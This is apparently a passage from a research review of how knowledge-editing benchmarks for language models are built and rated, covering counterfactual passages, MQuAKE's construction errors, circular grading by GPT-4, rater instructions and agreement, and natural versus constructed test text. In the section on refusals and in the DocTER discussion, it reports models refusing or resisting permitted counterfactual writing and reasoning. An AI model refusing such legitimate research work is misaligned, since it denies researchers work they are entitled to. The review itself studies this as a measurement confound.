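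Researchers still use these collections. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests a new editing method on both UnKEBench and AKEW. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes new passages with a newer model, Google's Gemini, but reuses the 2024 AKEW prompt word for word, including its only example, the phone from a truck company.

### When the model refuses to write

Models trained to be accurate may resist writing falsehoods. When ChatGPT received the claim that the United Kingdom is in Asia, it wrote a paragraph explaining that the country "is actually located in the continent of Europe". Wu, Pan and colleagues include this paragraph in their checking prompt as an example to reject.

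GPT-4 also often refused to include the edit when Rosati and colleagues first gave it the instructions they had written for LEME's human writers. They rewrote the prompts until refusals became less common, though some remained among the outputs they later analyzed. They gave GPT-4 no worked examples, partly to save money.

Rewriting the instructions complicates any comparison between LEME's human and GPT-4 passages, because the two sets differ in instructions as well as writers. The original instructions would not have allowed a fair comparison either, because a refusal is not evidence of how well GPT-4 can write a counterfactual passage.

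Filtering out refusals may also make a benchmark easier than the list of edits it started from. If a model refuses the most absurd edits most often, the edits that remain will be the more plausible ones. People can also find a false fact hard to write about, but LEME's writers completed all 12 edits they drew.

### Error rates in automatically built tests

The most thorough audit of automatically built editing data covers the test questions in *MQuAKE* (2023) rather than passages. *MQuAKE* tests whether an edit changes the answers to multi-hop questions, which combine several facts. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, for example, the answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too. A program builds each case by following a chain of two to four facts through part of Wikidata, and GPT-3.5 then turns the chain into a question in three different wordings.

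Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, examined the 3,000-case subset that most studies use and found these errors:

| Error | Cases affected, of 3,000 | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| All three wordings leave out part of the chain | 672 (22%) | GPT-3.5 |
| Another case's edit makes the expected answer wrong, with all cases edited | 998 (33%) | Program |
| An edit makes the expected answer to an unedited case wrong, with 100 cases edited | 2,013 (67%) | Program |
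| Two edits give the same fact different new objects | 3 | Program |
| The case duplicates another | 4 | Program |

GPT-3.5's errors are easy to miss because the questions read well. One chain links the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer, and the employer to its religion. GPT-3.5 wrote three questions for this chain, but all three asked about Mohler's own religion and left out the employer. A model that had correctly learned about a new employer would not need that knowledge to answer them. Of the full set of 9,171 cases, 2,830 (31%) have this fault.

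The program made errors because it checked each case on its own. One edit makes Nintendo the producer of the Ford Mustang, while another makes Fiat the producer. Either edit works alone, but applying both leaves no right answer. *DeepEdit* (2024) had already reported the same count of 998 broken answers and proposed a reduced set of 2,002 questions.

The 67% and the 76% that Zhong and colleagues report for a companion set of real updates apply only when a study makes some of the edits and also tests the unedited cases. The original MQuAKE paper and most later work tested only edited cases, so this problem doesn't affect their published results, though the missing information affects them all.

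Zhong and colleagues fixed the conflicts and duplicates by hand, then had Llama 3.1 405B, a larger and newer model, rewrite every question. Errors in the original dataset can still reach newer benchmarks. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* adds passages written by Gemini to MQuAKE but keeps the original questions and answers, so any faulty question it kept would still be faulty, however good the new passage is.

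No comparable audit covers a large set of generated passages. The closest is DocTER's review, in which 26% of documents were rejected or revised, similar to the share of incomplete questions in MQuAKE. But the two reviews used different standards, and DocTER's team caught the problems before releasing the data.

### The same model as writer, examiner and grader

In DocTER, ChatGPT wrote the documents, checked them and wrote the reasoning questions. It was also one of the four models that Wu, Wang and colleagues edited. Using the same model to write and check documents can hide errors, since a model that misinterprets an edit while writing may misinterpret it again while checking. If ChatGPT mistakes *Stacked* for a website, it is unlikely to reject a paragraph about a website, and it might write test questions about the site's users. An edited model would then score well for learning the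 wrong fact.

Circularity can also favor particular models, because a model may use text in its own style more easily. DocTER's results are consistent with this. With IKE, ChatGPT lost only 1.6 percentage points of efficacy when a document replaced the triple, while the other three models lost 9 to 11. On paraphrased prompts, ChatGPT lost 15 points and the others about 30. Wu, Wang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that stronger models handle long texts better, and ChatGPT was the strongest of the four.

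Other results are evidence against a large advantage from familiarity with the text. ChatGPT answered only 43% of DocTER's yes-or-no reasoning questions correctly when edited with documents, even though it had written both the documents and the questions. Its accuracy rose to 78% when it was prompted to reason step by step, and the researchers suspect that safety training had made it reluctant to reason from false facts. In AKEW, when IKE used ChatGPT's paragraphs instead of triples, Mistral lost 20 points and Vicuna, which was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, lost 23. If familiarity with ChatGPT's style helped much, Vicuna should have lost less than Mistral.

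LEME's grading is partly circular. Rosati and colleagues had too few human ratings to train an automatic rater, so they had GPT-4 produce 7,164 ratings using the same survey instructions given to people. They trained a smaller model, DeBERTa, on these ratings and used it to score passages from every editing method, including GPT-4's own. Before DeBERTa had seen any human ratings, it agreed moderately with people (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45). The final version reached 0.62, but it was trained on all the human ratings, so the higher figure is not an independent check.

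GPT-4 rated passages from GPT-J and Llama 2, so it never graded its own writing directly. But the human raters saw no GPT-4 passages either, so nobody has compared GPT-4's ratings with people's on the texts where bias in its ratings would matter most. Having people rate even a few dozen GPT-4 passages would show whether GPT-4 rates them too highly.

Most of these benchmarks don't rely on a single model for every step. DocTER takes its efficacy and locality tests from CounterFact, which uses templates written by people, and three people read every DocTER document. Using a different model for each step would also help, though models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. People are still the more reliable check if they compare the passage with the facts about its subject, but whoever approved the paragraph about *Stacked* only had to confirm that it mentioned Tamil.

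## How instructions to writers and raters decide what is measured

The person who approved the paragraph about *Stacked* was following instructions. Any instruction about a counterfactual passage is based on a theory of what an edit should change, even if the instruction's author never states it. Instructions based on a different theory would lead writers to produce different passages and raters to score the same passage differently.

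### Three instructions for one edit

LEME's writers had to write as if the edit were true, and TimeTravel's crowdworkers had to change as little as possible. In a benchmark called TAXI, participants had to let a subject inherit everything its new category implies. TAXI's categories are kinds of things, such as dogs and trumpets, so applying its rule to the Eiffel Tower means treating "Roman landmark" as a category. These constructed passages each follow one of the instructions:

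| Instruction | A correct passage |
|---|---|
| Write as if the edit were true | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, Italy. Gustave Eiffel's company completed it in 1889, and it has become a symbol of the city. |
| Change as little as possible | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, Italy. Gustave Eiffel's company completed it in 1889 for the world's fair in Paris, and it is a symbol of French engineering. |
| Inherit what the new category implies | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, Italy. Italian builders put it up, and Romans regard it as a symbol of their city. |

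All three passages place the tower in Rome and Rome in Italy, but they differ on the builder, the fair and what the tower symbolizes. An edited model that produced the second passage would satisfy TimeTravel's instruction but not TAXI's.

The instruction to write as if the edit were true leaves the most to the writer, because it doesn't specify whether the tower has always been in Rome or moved there last year. If it moved last year, the writer can keep everything about 1889 and the Paris fair. The second passage would therefore be acceptable under LEME's instruction too, and the third might be.

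An instruction to change as little as possible can mean changing the fewest words or the fewest facts. In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris," replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes one word but also moves the park to Rome. Keeping the park in Paris changes only the tower's location, but the writer has to rewrite more of the sentence because the tower can no longer stand in the park.

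Qin and colleagues wanted minimal changes because a writer can make them only by working out which events depended on the one that changed. Raters' preferences also depended on the question they were asked. In paired comparisons, they preferred the human ending to the strongest model's by 52% to 10% for respecting the changed event, but only by 25% to 22% for relevance to the original plot. The TimeTravel endings are still used as reference texts, for instance in *DTO* (2026), which trains models to rewrite stories, so the 2019 instruction to make minimal changes still influences what counts as a good rewrite.

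Asking a language model for a minimal change can also alter its output greatly. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions from short descriptions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to revise the description so that its own prediction would flip. With no other constraint, 97% of the revisions in the income task flipped the prediction, but many of the models' changes were far larger than necessary. In a house-price task, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the income revisions flipped the prediction.

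Rewording each prompt in twenty ways made little difference on the one model tested, so the effect seems to come from what the prompt requested and not from its phrasing. The descriptions had only two to four features, and the models had to predict their own behavior, which writing a passage doesn't require. But a passage could fail in a similar way, since a model told to change very little might write that the tower is in Rome and still say that it is in France.

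### What LEME's raters had to judge

Eight graduate students in computer science volunteered to rate passages for Rosati and colleagues. Each student read nine pairs of passages, and each pair had a subject passage (called the "main passage" in the survey) and a related passage. The students also saw the new fact and a list of old facts, then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

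The two statements about edit consistency set different standards. The subject passage had to be "written as if the new fact is true", while the related passage only had to "not contradict the new fact". An article about the Champ de Mars that never mentions the Eiffel Tower meets the second standard automatically.

The survey's worked examples blur this difference. The heading above the example for related passages is about "evidence" that the new fact is true. A rater who followed the heading would mark down an article that doesn't mention the tower, but a rater who followed the statement would give it full marks.

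The statements about factual consistency are harder to interpret. Raters had to judge whether, "ignoring the new fact", most of the old facts were still true in the passage. This could mean setting aside whatever the edit changes and checking the rest, or forgetting the edit and checking every old fact. The survey's introduction supports the first reading, since raters learn there that some old facts may change, such as the tower's location in Paris. But in a worked example, a passage with the tower in Rome gets the lowest rating because one of the old facts is that the tower is in France, which supports the second reading.

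LEME's sample prompt for the Eiffel Tower lists four properties: city, country, location and architect. A passage that moves the tower and the park to Rome keeps only the architect. If raters consider only the facts that the edit should leave unchanged, the passage deserves a 7. It deserves a low score if they consider all four, because three have changed. A passage from an unedited model that leaves the tower in Paris does well under either reading.

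### The Champ de Mars in two cities

The worked examples for the related passage rate the same park in opposite ways:

| Related passage | Fits the new fact | Keeps the old facts | Agrees with the subject passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Champ de Mars is in Rome | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| The Champ de Mars is in Paris, near the tower | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

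Neither version can get top marks for both edit consistency and factual consistency. Each averages 4 if it gets a 7 on one and a 1 on the other. An article that leaves the park in Paris and doesn't mention the tower is most likely to get a 7 on all three. The article's prompt includes a request for nearby landmarks, so omitting the tower ignores part of the prompt, but none of the nine statements covers omissions.

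This affects comparisons between sources, because a writer who treats the edit as true and moves the park can lose points for factual consistency, while an unedited model that leaves the park in Paris gains them. If raters resolve the conflict differently, a good passage can also get a middling average. An average of 4 might mean that every rater found the passage mediocre, or that half gave it a 7 and half a 1.

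The conflict arises only when the edit could affect one of the listed facts. Atlantic Records can release Olu Dara's album whether it is jazz or opera, so that fact creates no conflict. Rosati and colleagues accept that some edits should overturn old facts, and they want their scores to show the trade-off between making an edit and preserving old facts. The scores can show this only if raters share a rule about which old facts should change. LEME's automatic scores also depend on the wording of the instructions, because they are based on how GPT-4 interprets it.

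Rosati and colleagues told raters that an AI system had generated all the passages, including the 24 that people wrote. Using one label kept raters from favoring human writing on principle, but it may have changed what they looked for. Someone expecting machine errors might take Dara's "jazz opera" for a malfunction, when a person invented it to reconcile two facts. The naturalness statement, that the text is "close to what a human would write", also makes little sense for text that a human wrote. The researchers had no second group rate the passages under a different label, so the size of any effect is unknown.

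### How far the raters agreed

Raters who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by accident. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

On this scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two raters label ten passages as either consistent with an edit or contradicting it:

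| | Both choose "consistent" | Both choose "contradicts" | They differ | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Second set | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

In the first set, the 20 labels divide evenly. Two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19), or about 0.53, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. In the second set, 18 of the 20 labels are "consistent", so two random labels differ only 19% of the time. The raters differ on 20% of the passages, slightly worse than chance. On a seven-point scale, alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 6 against a 7 counts for less than a 1 against a 7.

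Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw tentative conclusions from about 0.67, and discard data below that. All of LEME's survey values are lower:

| What raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Edit consistency | 0.55 |
| Factual consistency | 0.21 |
| Naturalness | 0.21 |
| Topicality (staying on the subject) | 0.09 |
| Consistency between the two passages | 0.01 |
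| Consistency within a passage | −0.02 |
| All questions together | about 0.34 |

Overall agreement between raters (alpha) was about 0.3 at first. Rosati and colleagues then recruited four more students to replace surveys that showed very low agreement or gave the middle score throughout, but this raised alpha only to 0.348. Replacing raters because they disagree tends to raise alpha by itself, so a new group of raters might agree even less.

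The conflicting examples may have contributed to the low value for factual consistency, although naturalness had the same value without any conflict over the park. For naturalness and topicality, a separate problem was that one rating had to cover both passages. If the subject passage is gibberish and the related passage is fine, raters have to decide how to combine the two judgments.

Rosati and colleagues take the values near zero to mean that participants generally did not understand those questions. Another possible cause, illustrated by the second set in the example, is that few passages contradict themselves, so nearly all the ratings are high and small differences are enough to bring alpha down to zero. The automatic rater shows the same pattern. On internal consistency, it came within one point of the human rating 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.12. On edit consistency, it came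 that close 86% of the time, and alpha was 0.78. Whatever the cause, the human ratings of self-contradiction are a poor basis for telling one passage from another.

People agreed more on a narrower task. Four of the LEME researchers marked whether passages supported a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", contradicted it or did neither. Alpha was 0.63 on 186 trial pairs and 0.65 on another 540. The labelers had to decide only whether a passage put the Champ de Mars in Rome, not whether it ought to be there. But they were researchers on the project and had three options instead of seven, so the narrower instruction may explain only part of the improvement.

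The labeling guidelines also have problems. A passage "supports" a claim if it gives some evidence for it, but contradicts the claim if it conflicts with it "even a little". The Dara passage, which describes an opera singer who is also a jazz musician, could fit either rule. The guidelines' example of a neutral passage is labeled "contradicts", apparently by mistake. The method also counts every overturned old fact as a contradiction, even if the fact had to change.

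### When the instruction states the rule

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, avoided much of this ambiguity by telling people exactly what should change. Their benchmark has 976 hand-built edits, each of which moves a subject into a new category, for example making a Siamese cat a kind of dog. To check that people could answer the questions, they recruited 19 online participants in the United States, who each answered 100 multiple-choice questions.

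The instructions asked participants to imagine, for instance, that "a Parrot is a kind of fish", and explained that the parrot should then have scales and swim. One question supposed that the Martin D-28, a guitar, was a kind of trumpet and asked whether it had three valves (the intended answer), 17 pads, six strings or 88 keys. Participants chose the intended answer 86.8% of the time, and the best participant scored 95 out of 100.

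This shows that people know enough about trumpets and fish to apply the rule, and that most of the intended answers follow from it. So when an edited model gets a question wrong, a flawed question is probably not the cause. But the 86.8% is not evidence that people would naturally expect a guitar to gain valves, because the instructions told them to assume something of the kind. In real life, reclassifying a thing usually doesn't change it, just as whales kept their fins when naturalists stopped calling them fish.

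Participants told to change as little as possible would answer that the D-28 still has six strings, which was one of the options. If they followed that instruction perfectly, they would match TAXI's intended answers only on properties that the old and new categories share. Judging by the averages that Powell and colleagues report for their editing methods, about one question in six concerns such a property. The same careful person could therefore score around 16% under this instruction and around 87% under the other. An instruction to answer as if the edit were true would probably produce scores in between, with more disagreement among participants.

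The instruction given to participants also complicates the comparison between people and edited models. On properties that should change, people answered 86% of the questions correctly and the best editing method 47%. That method put a sentence such as "Imagine that a Martin D-28 was a kind of trumpet" before each question. The participants had also read an explanation of inheritance that was not in the model's prompt, although Powell and colleagues consider the human and model results directly comparable. Adding the explanation to the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from its absence.

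### Writers copy the examples

Instructions usually come with examples, and writers imitate them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks written by crowdworkers, most of them collections of questions. For each one, they found the most common word pattern in the examples given to the workers, then searched for it in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the data. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a passage refers to, some version of "What is the name" appeared in 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions that workers wrote.

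The pattern could simply be the natural way to ask such questions, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment. They asked graduate students to write questions from the original instructions, with and without the examples, and received responses from ten of them:

| Task | Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Who or what a passage refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

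The number of different patterns also rose without examples, from 4 to 10 in the first task and from 5 to 9 in the second. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the differences are large. Warning writers not to copy may not be enough. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2008 experiment in which people who were asked for creative ideas unknowingly borrowed from the examples, even after being told not to.

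This copying can distort test results. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. The smaller version of the T5 model averaged 55.9 on the familiar pattern and 42.2 on other questions. With the full training data, the gap shrank to about four points, and was smaller still for the larger version.

Counterfactual passages are longer than these questions, and writers could copy an example's way of handling the old fact. If a project gave its writers the Dara paragraphs as the only example, many might keep the old fact beside the new one. An edited model that did the same would then match the reference passages well, even though it had not replaced the old fact. Giving more examples doesn't necessarily help, since workers exaggerated the pattern in several benchmarks that had supplied relatively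 many. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool.

### Language models copy them too

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave language models the same instructions that crowdworkers had received for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Writers had to read a sentence and then write one that must be true given the original, one that might be true and one that must be false. In a good dataset, it should be hard to tell which is which without seeing the original sentence. A classifier given only the new sentences correctly labeled 72% of the crowdworkers' sentences and 86 to 96% of those from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral.

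The models' sentences were highly repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 false sentences. Many of the words that gave away the answer came from the prompt, such as "couch" in Mistral's false sentences. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that this reflects language models' known tendency to copy from their input. They didn't test a prompt without those words, so some of the repetition might have occurred anyway.

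Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, provide better evidence of cause and effect because they controlled the examples in the prompt. They asked four models to generate records about people, such as census entries, and changed details like race in a chosen share of the examples. The generated records shifted in the same direction, even when the skew was mild. Instructions meant to counter the shift reduced it but didn't reliably remove it. The records are tables, so the size of the effect may be different for prose passages.

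Copying can involve content as well as wording. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) compares search queries written by people with queries from language models told to play someone looking for information. The models' queries contained concepts from the document that held the answer, although nothing in the searcher's backstory suggested them. A model writing a counterfactual passage could similarly include "Paris" if the prompt mentions the old fact, and a tester might mistake this for a deliberate choice about what the edit leaves unchanged.

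*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompts had a weaker influence. Adding examples to a prompt sometimes brought the overall style of generated text closer to human writing, but usually only slightly. Llama 8B, a small model, was an exception and improved drastically on stories and news summaries. Rewording the prompt changed the scores, mostly for smaller models, but not the ranking of the models. These results are compatible with the copying in the other studies, because a model can repeat one phrase thousands of times without changing its average style much.

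In model editing, AKEW's prompt is the obvious one to test. It contains a single example, about a truck company that makes phones. Researchers could generate passages for the same edits with that example, with a different one and with none. If the passages written without it explained more often how an unlikely fact came about, the example rather than the model would account for part of the style that AKEW's 1,411 paragraphs share.

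## Whether natural text is a harder test than constructed text

Nobody writes Wikipedia articles to test edited models, so sentences from them could be a harder test than passages that follow a benchmark's instructions. AKEW compared Wikipedia with ChatGPT as the source of an edit, not as the source of the text that tests it. Edits usually look worse on natural text, but in most of the studies the natural text also requires different knowledge from the constructed text.

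### Wikipedia sentences and handmade probes

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023). Onoe, Zhang and colleagues taught models about things too recent to be in their training data, such as new television shows and hurricanes. They gave each editing method a one-sentence definition of each new thing. Apart from those of some invented people, the definitions were true, so this tested adding facts rather than replacing them.

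The constructed test, Entity Inferences, has 170 sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, each with about ten possible answers. For example, one definition describes *Dracula* as a horror drama, and the model has to choose an answer such as "scared" or "athletic" to complete "Dracula makes me feel".

The natural test uses 1,000 sentences from the ECBD dataset, which the team had introduced in *Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A program takes the first sentence of a Wikipedia article as the definition, picks test sentences from later paragraphs, and hides a few words soon after the subject's name. In "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram DNA inside the cell", it hides the last four words. When the team replaced the subject's name with "the entity", the median perplexity of the hidden words rose by 32%, so these words usually have some connection to the subject.

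The table gives the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better. A perplexity of 38.8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 39 equally likely tokens. ECBD-easy contains only Wikipedia sentences whose hidden words also appear in the definition.

| Method | Entity Inferences, accuracy (%) | ECBD, perplexity | ECBD-easy, perplexity |
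|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.1 | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Full fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Another entity's definition in the prompt | 27.7 | 55.1 | 35.7 |

On the handmade probes, fine-tuning achieved 91% of the improvement that came from putting the definition in the prompt, but on Wikipedia sentences it achieved only 12%. The other two models followed the same pattern. Fine-tuning raised T5's accuracy on the probes from 42.9% to 64.7% but left its ECBD perplexity at 17.0. ROME, which Onoe and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL, reached 54.3% on the probes, but its perplexity on ECBD was over 100. They left the perplexity result out of their main comparison because general definitions don't fit ROME's triple format.

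### Overlap explains much of the difference

The ECBD-easy results complicate the conclusion that natural text is harder. The 152 sentences in ECBD-easy also come from Wikipedia, but fine-tuning cut their perplexity by 43%, compared with 5% on ECBD as a whole. Even MEND, which worsened results on ECBD as a whole, did well on them. When the edit already contains the missing words, a method can succeed by making those words more probable, whether the test sentence is natural or constructed.

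In the two main tests, the answer appears in the definition for 92 of the 170 handmade probes (54%) but only 29 of the 1,000 ECBD sentences (3%).

In many of the other ECBD sentences, nobody could infer the hidden words from the definition. One definition describes Cravity as a South Korean boy band formed by Starship Entertainment. The test sentence is about Cravity winning a "New Artist Award", and the hidden words are "their first award". A model could learn the definition perfectly and still fail to predict them. Onoe and colleagues acknowledge this problem and created the handmade probes partly to avoid it.

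The definition must still be useful for some of the sentences, since putting it in the prompt lowered perplexity by 16.3 points. On GPT-Neo, the benefit didn't come just from the extra text, because another entity's definition made the predictions worse. So the definition contained useful information that fine-tuning mostly failed to add to the model.

The tests also differed in scoring and training. Choosing among ten answers is easier than predicting words from the whole vocabulary. For the main results, the researchers fine-tuned for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.0005 on the probes, but for five passes at 0.000003 on ECBD. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was about 170 times higher for the probes. The lighter training on ECBD probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, though, because further training made the perplexity worse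 in a separate ECBD experiment with a higher learning rate.

This is good evidence that the methods of 2023 were better at getting models to repeat information than to draw inferences from it, but it is little evidence about whether natural wording itself makes a test harder. A cleaner test would compare each ECBD sentence with a version written by researchers that has the same hidden words and the same connection to the definition.

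### What later methods achieve

In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) used both tests again with a better method. A language model first writes five continuations of the definition. The method then uses two copies of the model being edited, a teacher with the definition in its prompt and a student without it. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's predictions for the continuations.

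These are the results for GPT-Neo. The ECBD sentences come from 2022, so their perplexities are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Method | Entity Inferences, accuracy (%) | ECBD 2022, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.1 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 28.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5 | 28.9 |
| Distillation, with continuations by GPT-3.5 | 65.9 | 25.3 |
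| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 21.9 |

The two kinds of test favor different methods. Fine-tuning on the continuations scored highest on the handmade probes, but on Wikipedia sentences it did slightly worse than fine-tuning on the definition alone and clearly worse than distillation. The probes alone would have given no reason to prefer distillation, which scored one sentence out of 170 lower on them than fine-tuning on the continuations.

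Distillation's advantage didn't extend to CounterFact. On 150 of its false edits to GPT-2 XL, distillation scored 79.3 on efficacy and 68.0 on paraphrases, while ROME scored 100 and 95.3. CounterFact combines template sentences with false facts, so either could be the reason. Still, a method that teaches true facts well, as measured on Wikipedia, may not do well on counterfactual passages.

More recently, *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) found the same effect of overlap in constructed questions. It used RippleEdits, a set of questions about the consequences of edits, and separated out those whose answers appear word for word in the edit. Full fine-tuning of a small Llama model raised accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered it on the rest from 9.2% to 7.8%.

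Their own method, PropMEND, trains MEND's auxiliary networks on questions about the consequences of an edit instead of rewordings of it. It scored 75.7% on questions whose answer was in the edit and 22.4% on those whose answer wasn't. The lower score equals that from putting the new fact in the prompt and is nearly twice that of the next best editing method. Some of the failures aren't due to editing, since many questions concern obscure people and places that the small model didn't already know about.

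Constructed questions can also be too hard for every editor tested. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editors, including MEMIT, on 100 RippleEdits edits to well-known subjects. All three scored zero on questions that reach the edited fact through a different subject. For the Eiffel Tower edit, such a question might ask for the location of the most famous tower by Gustave Eiffel's company. The editors scored between 26% and 50% on questions that start from the edited subject and then ask about the new object, such as which country the tower is in.

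### Editing with simple text and testing on natural text

In another group of tests, the edit is made with simple text and scored on something more complex. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, call the simple text a canonical example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The edited model must then assign at least 20% probability to "Port Louis" at the right point in a paragraph about Mauritius. For the chief executives of companies, the threshold is 5%. The thresholds are low because a paragraph could reasonably continue in many ways.

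The method must also leave the rest of the model almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues allow the model's average loss on general text (the logarithm of its perplexity) to rise by at most 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%.

Three of the six tests concern facts. The last column gives the largest improvement on GPT-J across three methods and the three limits.

| Test | Text for the edit | Text for the test | Success before (%) | Largest gain (points) |
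|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | One sentence | Paragraph by GPT-4 | 42.8 | 11.2 |
| Chief executives | One sentence | Paragraph by GPT-4 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Temporal | Paragraph by GPT-4 | Opening of a Wikipedia article | 47.8 | 0.4 |

Temporal, which covers people and things that became prominent after 2019, is the only one of the three scored on natural text, and the methods hardly improved results on it. But it differs from the other two in the same way ECBD differs from the handmade probes. An edit about a capital states exactly the fact being tested, whereas a GPT-4 paragraph about a person might not. In the example that Hewitt and colleagues print, the paragraph describes the singer Phoebe Bridgers as a rising star of alternative music, but the correct answer is Pasadena, her birthplace, which the excerpt doesn't mention.

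The form of the edit also matters. MEMIT improved the capitals score of a different model, Pythia 6.9B, by only 2.7 points when given the plain sentence, but by 21.0 points when the words naming the subject were also marked. A low score on natural text can therefore result from giving an editor information in a form it can't use.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, reused Temporal to test a method that stores edits in a copy of one of the model's layers and switches to that copy when a prompt seems relevant. They compared each edited model's score on the GPT-4 text that made the edit with its score on the real continuation of the Wikipedia article. After 75 edits to GPT-J, the scores were:

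| Method | GPT-4 text used for the edit | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for forgetting | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| MEMIT, all edits at once | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| GRACE, which stores edits in a lookup table | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| WISE | 0.96 | 0.37 |

Every editing method in the table improved more on the GPT-4 text than on the Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning is the clearest case, with gains of 0.25 on the GPT-4 text and 0.01 on the Wikipedia text. But the methods trained on the GPT-4 text, so a high score there could be memorization. The Wikipedia text could be harder because it is natural or because the methods had not seen it. Testing on a new GPT-4 paragraph about the same subjects would separate these explanations. If the edited models did as poorly on that paragraph as on the Wikipedia text, natural wording would not explain the difficulty.

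Scores on the two versions of Temporal are not comparable. Hewitt and colleagues count a success when the right words get at least 5% probability, while Wang and colleagues give 80% as an example of their threshold. Unedited GPT-J scored 47.8% in one paper and 21% in the other.

### Questions that a language model writes

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared human-written and synthetic tests more directly, although not for model editing. They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading-comprehension benchmarks that crowdworkers and researchers had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both use Wikipedia passages and include small changes to a passage or question that can alter the answer.

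In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". In the changed version, only the automobile survives. A question about whether he could use his guitar after the fire should get a different answer for each version.

As with LEME's GPT-4 passages, the original instructions, written for people, worked badly as prompts, so the researchers had to break the task into steps, generate several candidates and filter them. One of the researchers judged that 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions in the final samples followed the original guidelines.

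Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human-written and generated items. They preferred GPT-4's paraphrased CondaQA passages by 32% to 19%, with the rest tied, but preferred the human versions of DROP's harder, multi-step questions by 34% to 19%. Gill and colleagues suggest the generated items often did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

Five models then answered both versions. The DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. The CondaQA scores are the percentage of bundles in which a model answered the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage.

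| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones, and the ranking stayed the same. The CondaQA results are less consistent. Three models scored higher on the generated version, but Llama went from first place on the human bundles to last on the generated ones. Judging by the percentages, each version had only about 44 bundles, so chance could explain some of the reordering.

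Question selection may explain part of the difficulty gap. DROP includes only questions that an older model failed to answer, and Gill and colleagues deliberately didn't apply that filter to GPT-4's questions. They also dropped generated questions unless at least two of three people agreed on the answer, which could have removed some hard ones.

Generating the questions cost a fraction of what the original crowdsourcing did, but the team also paid people $1,744 to check them by supplying 1,242 answers.

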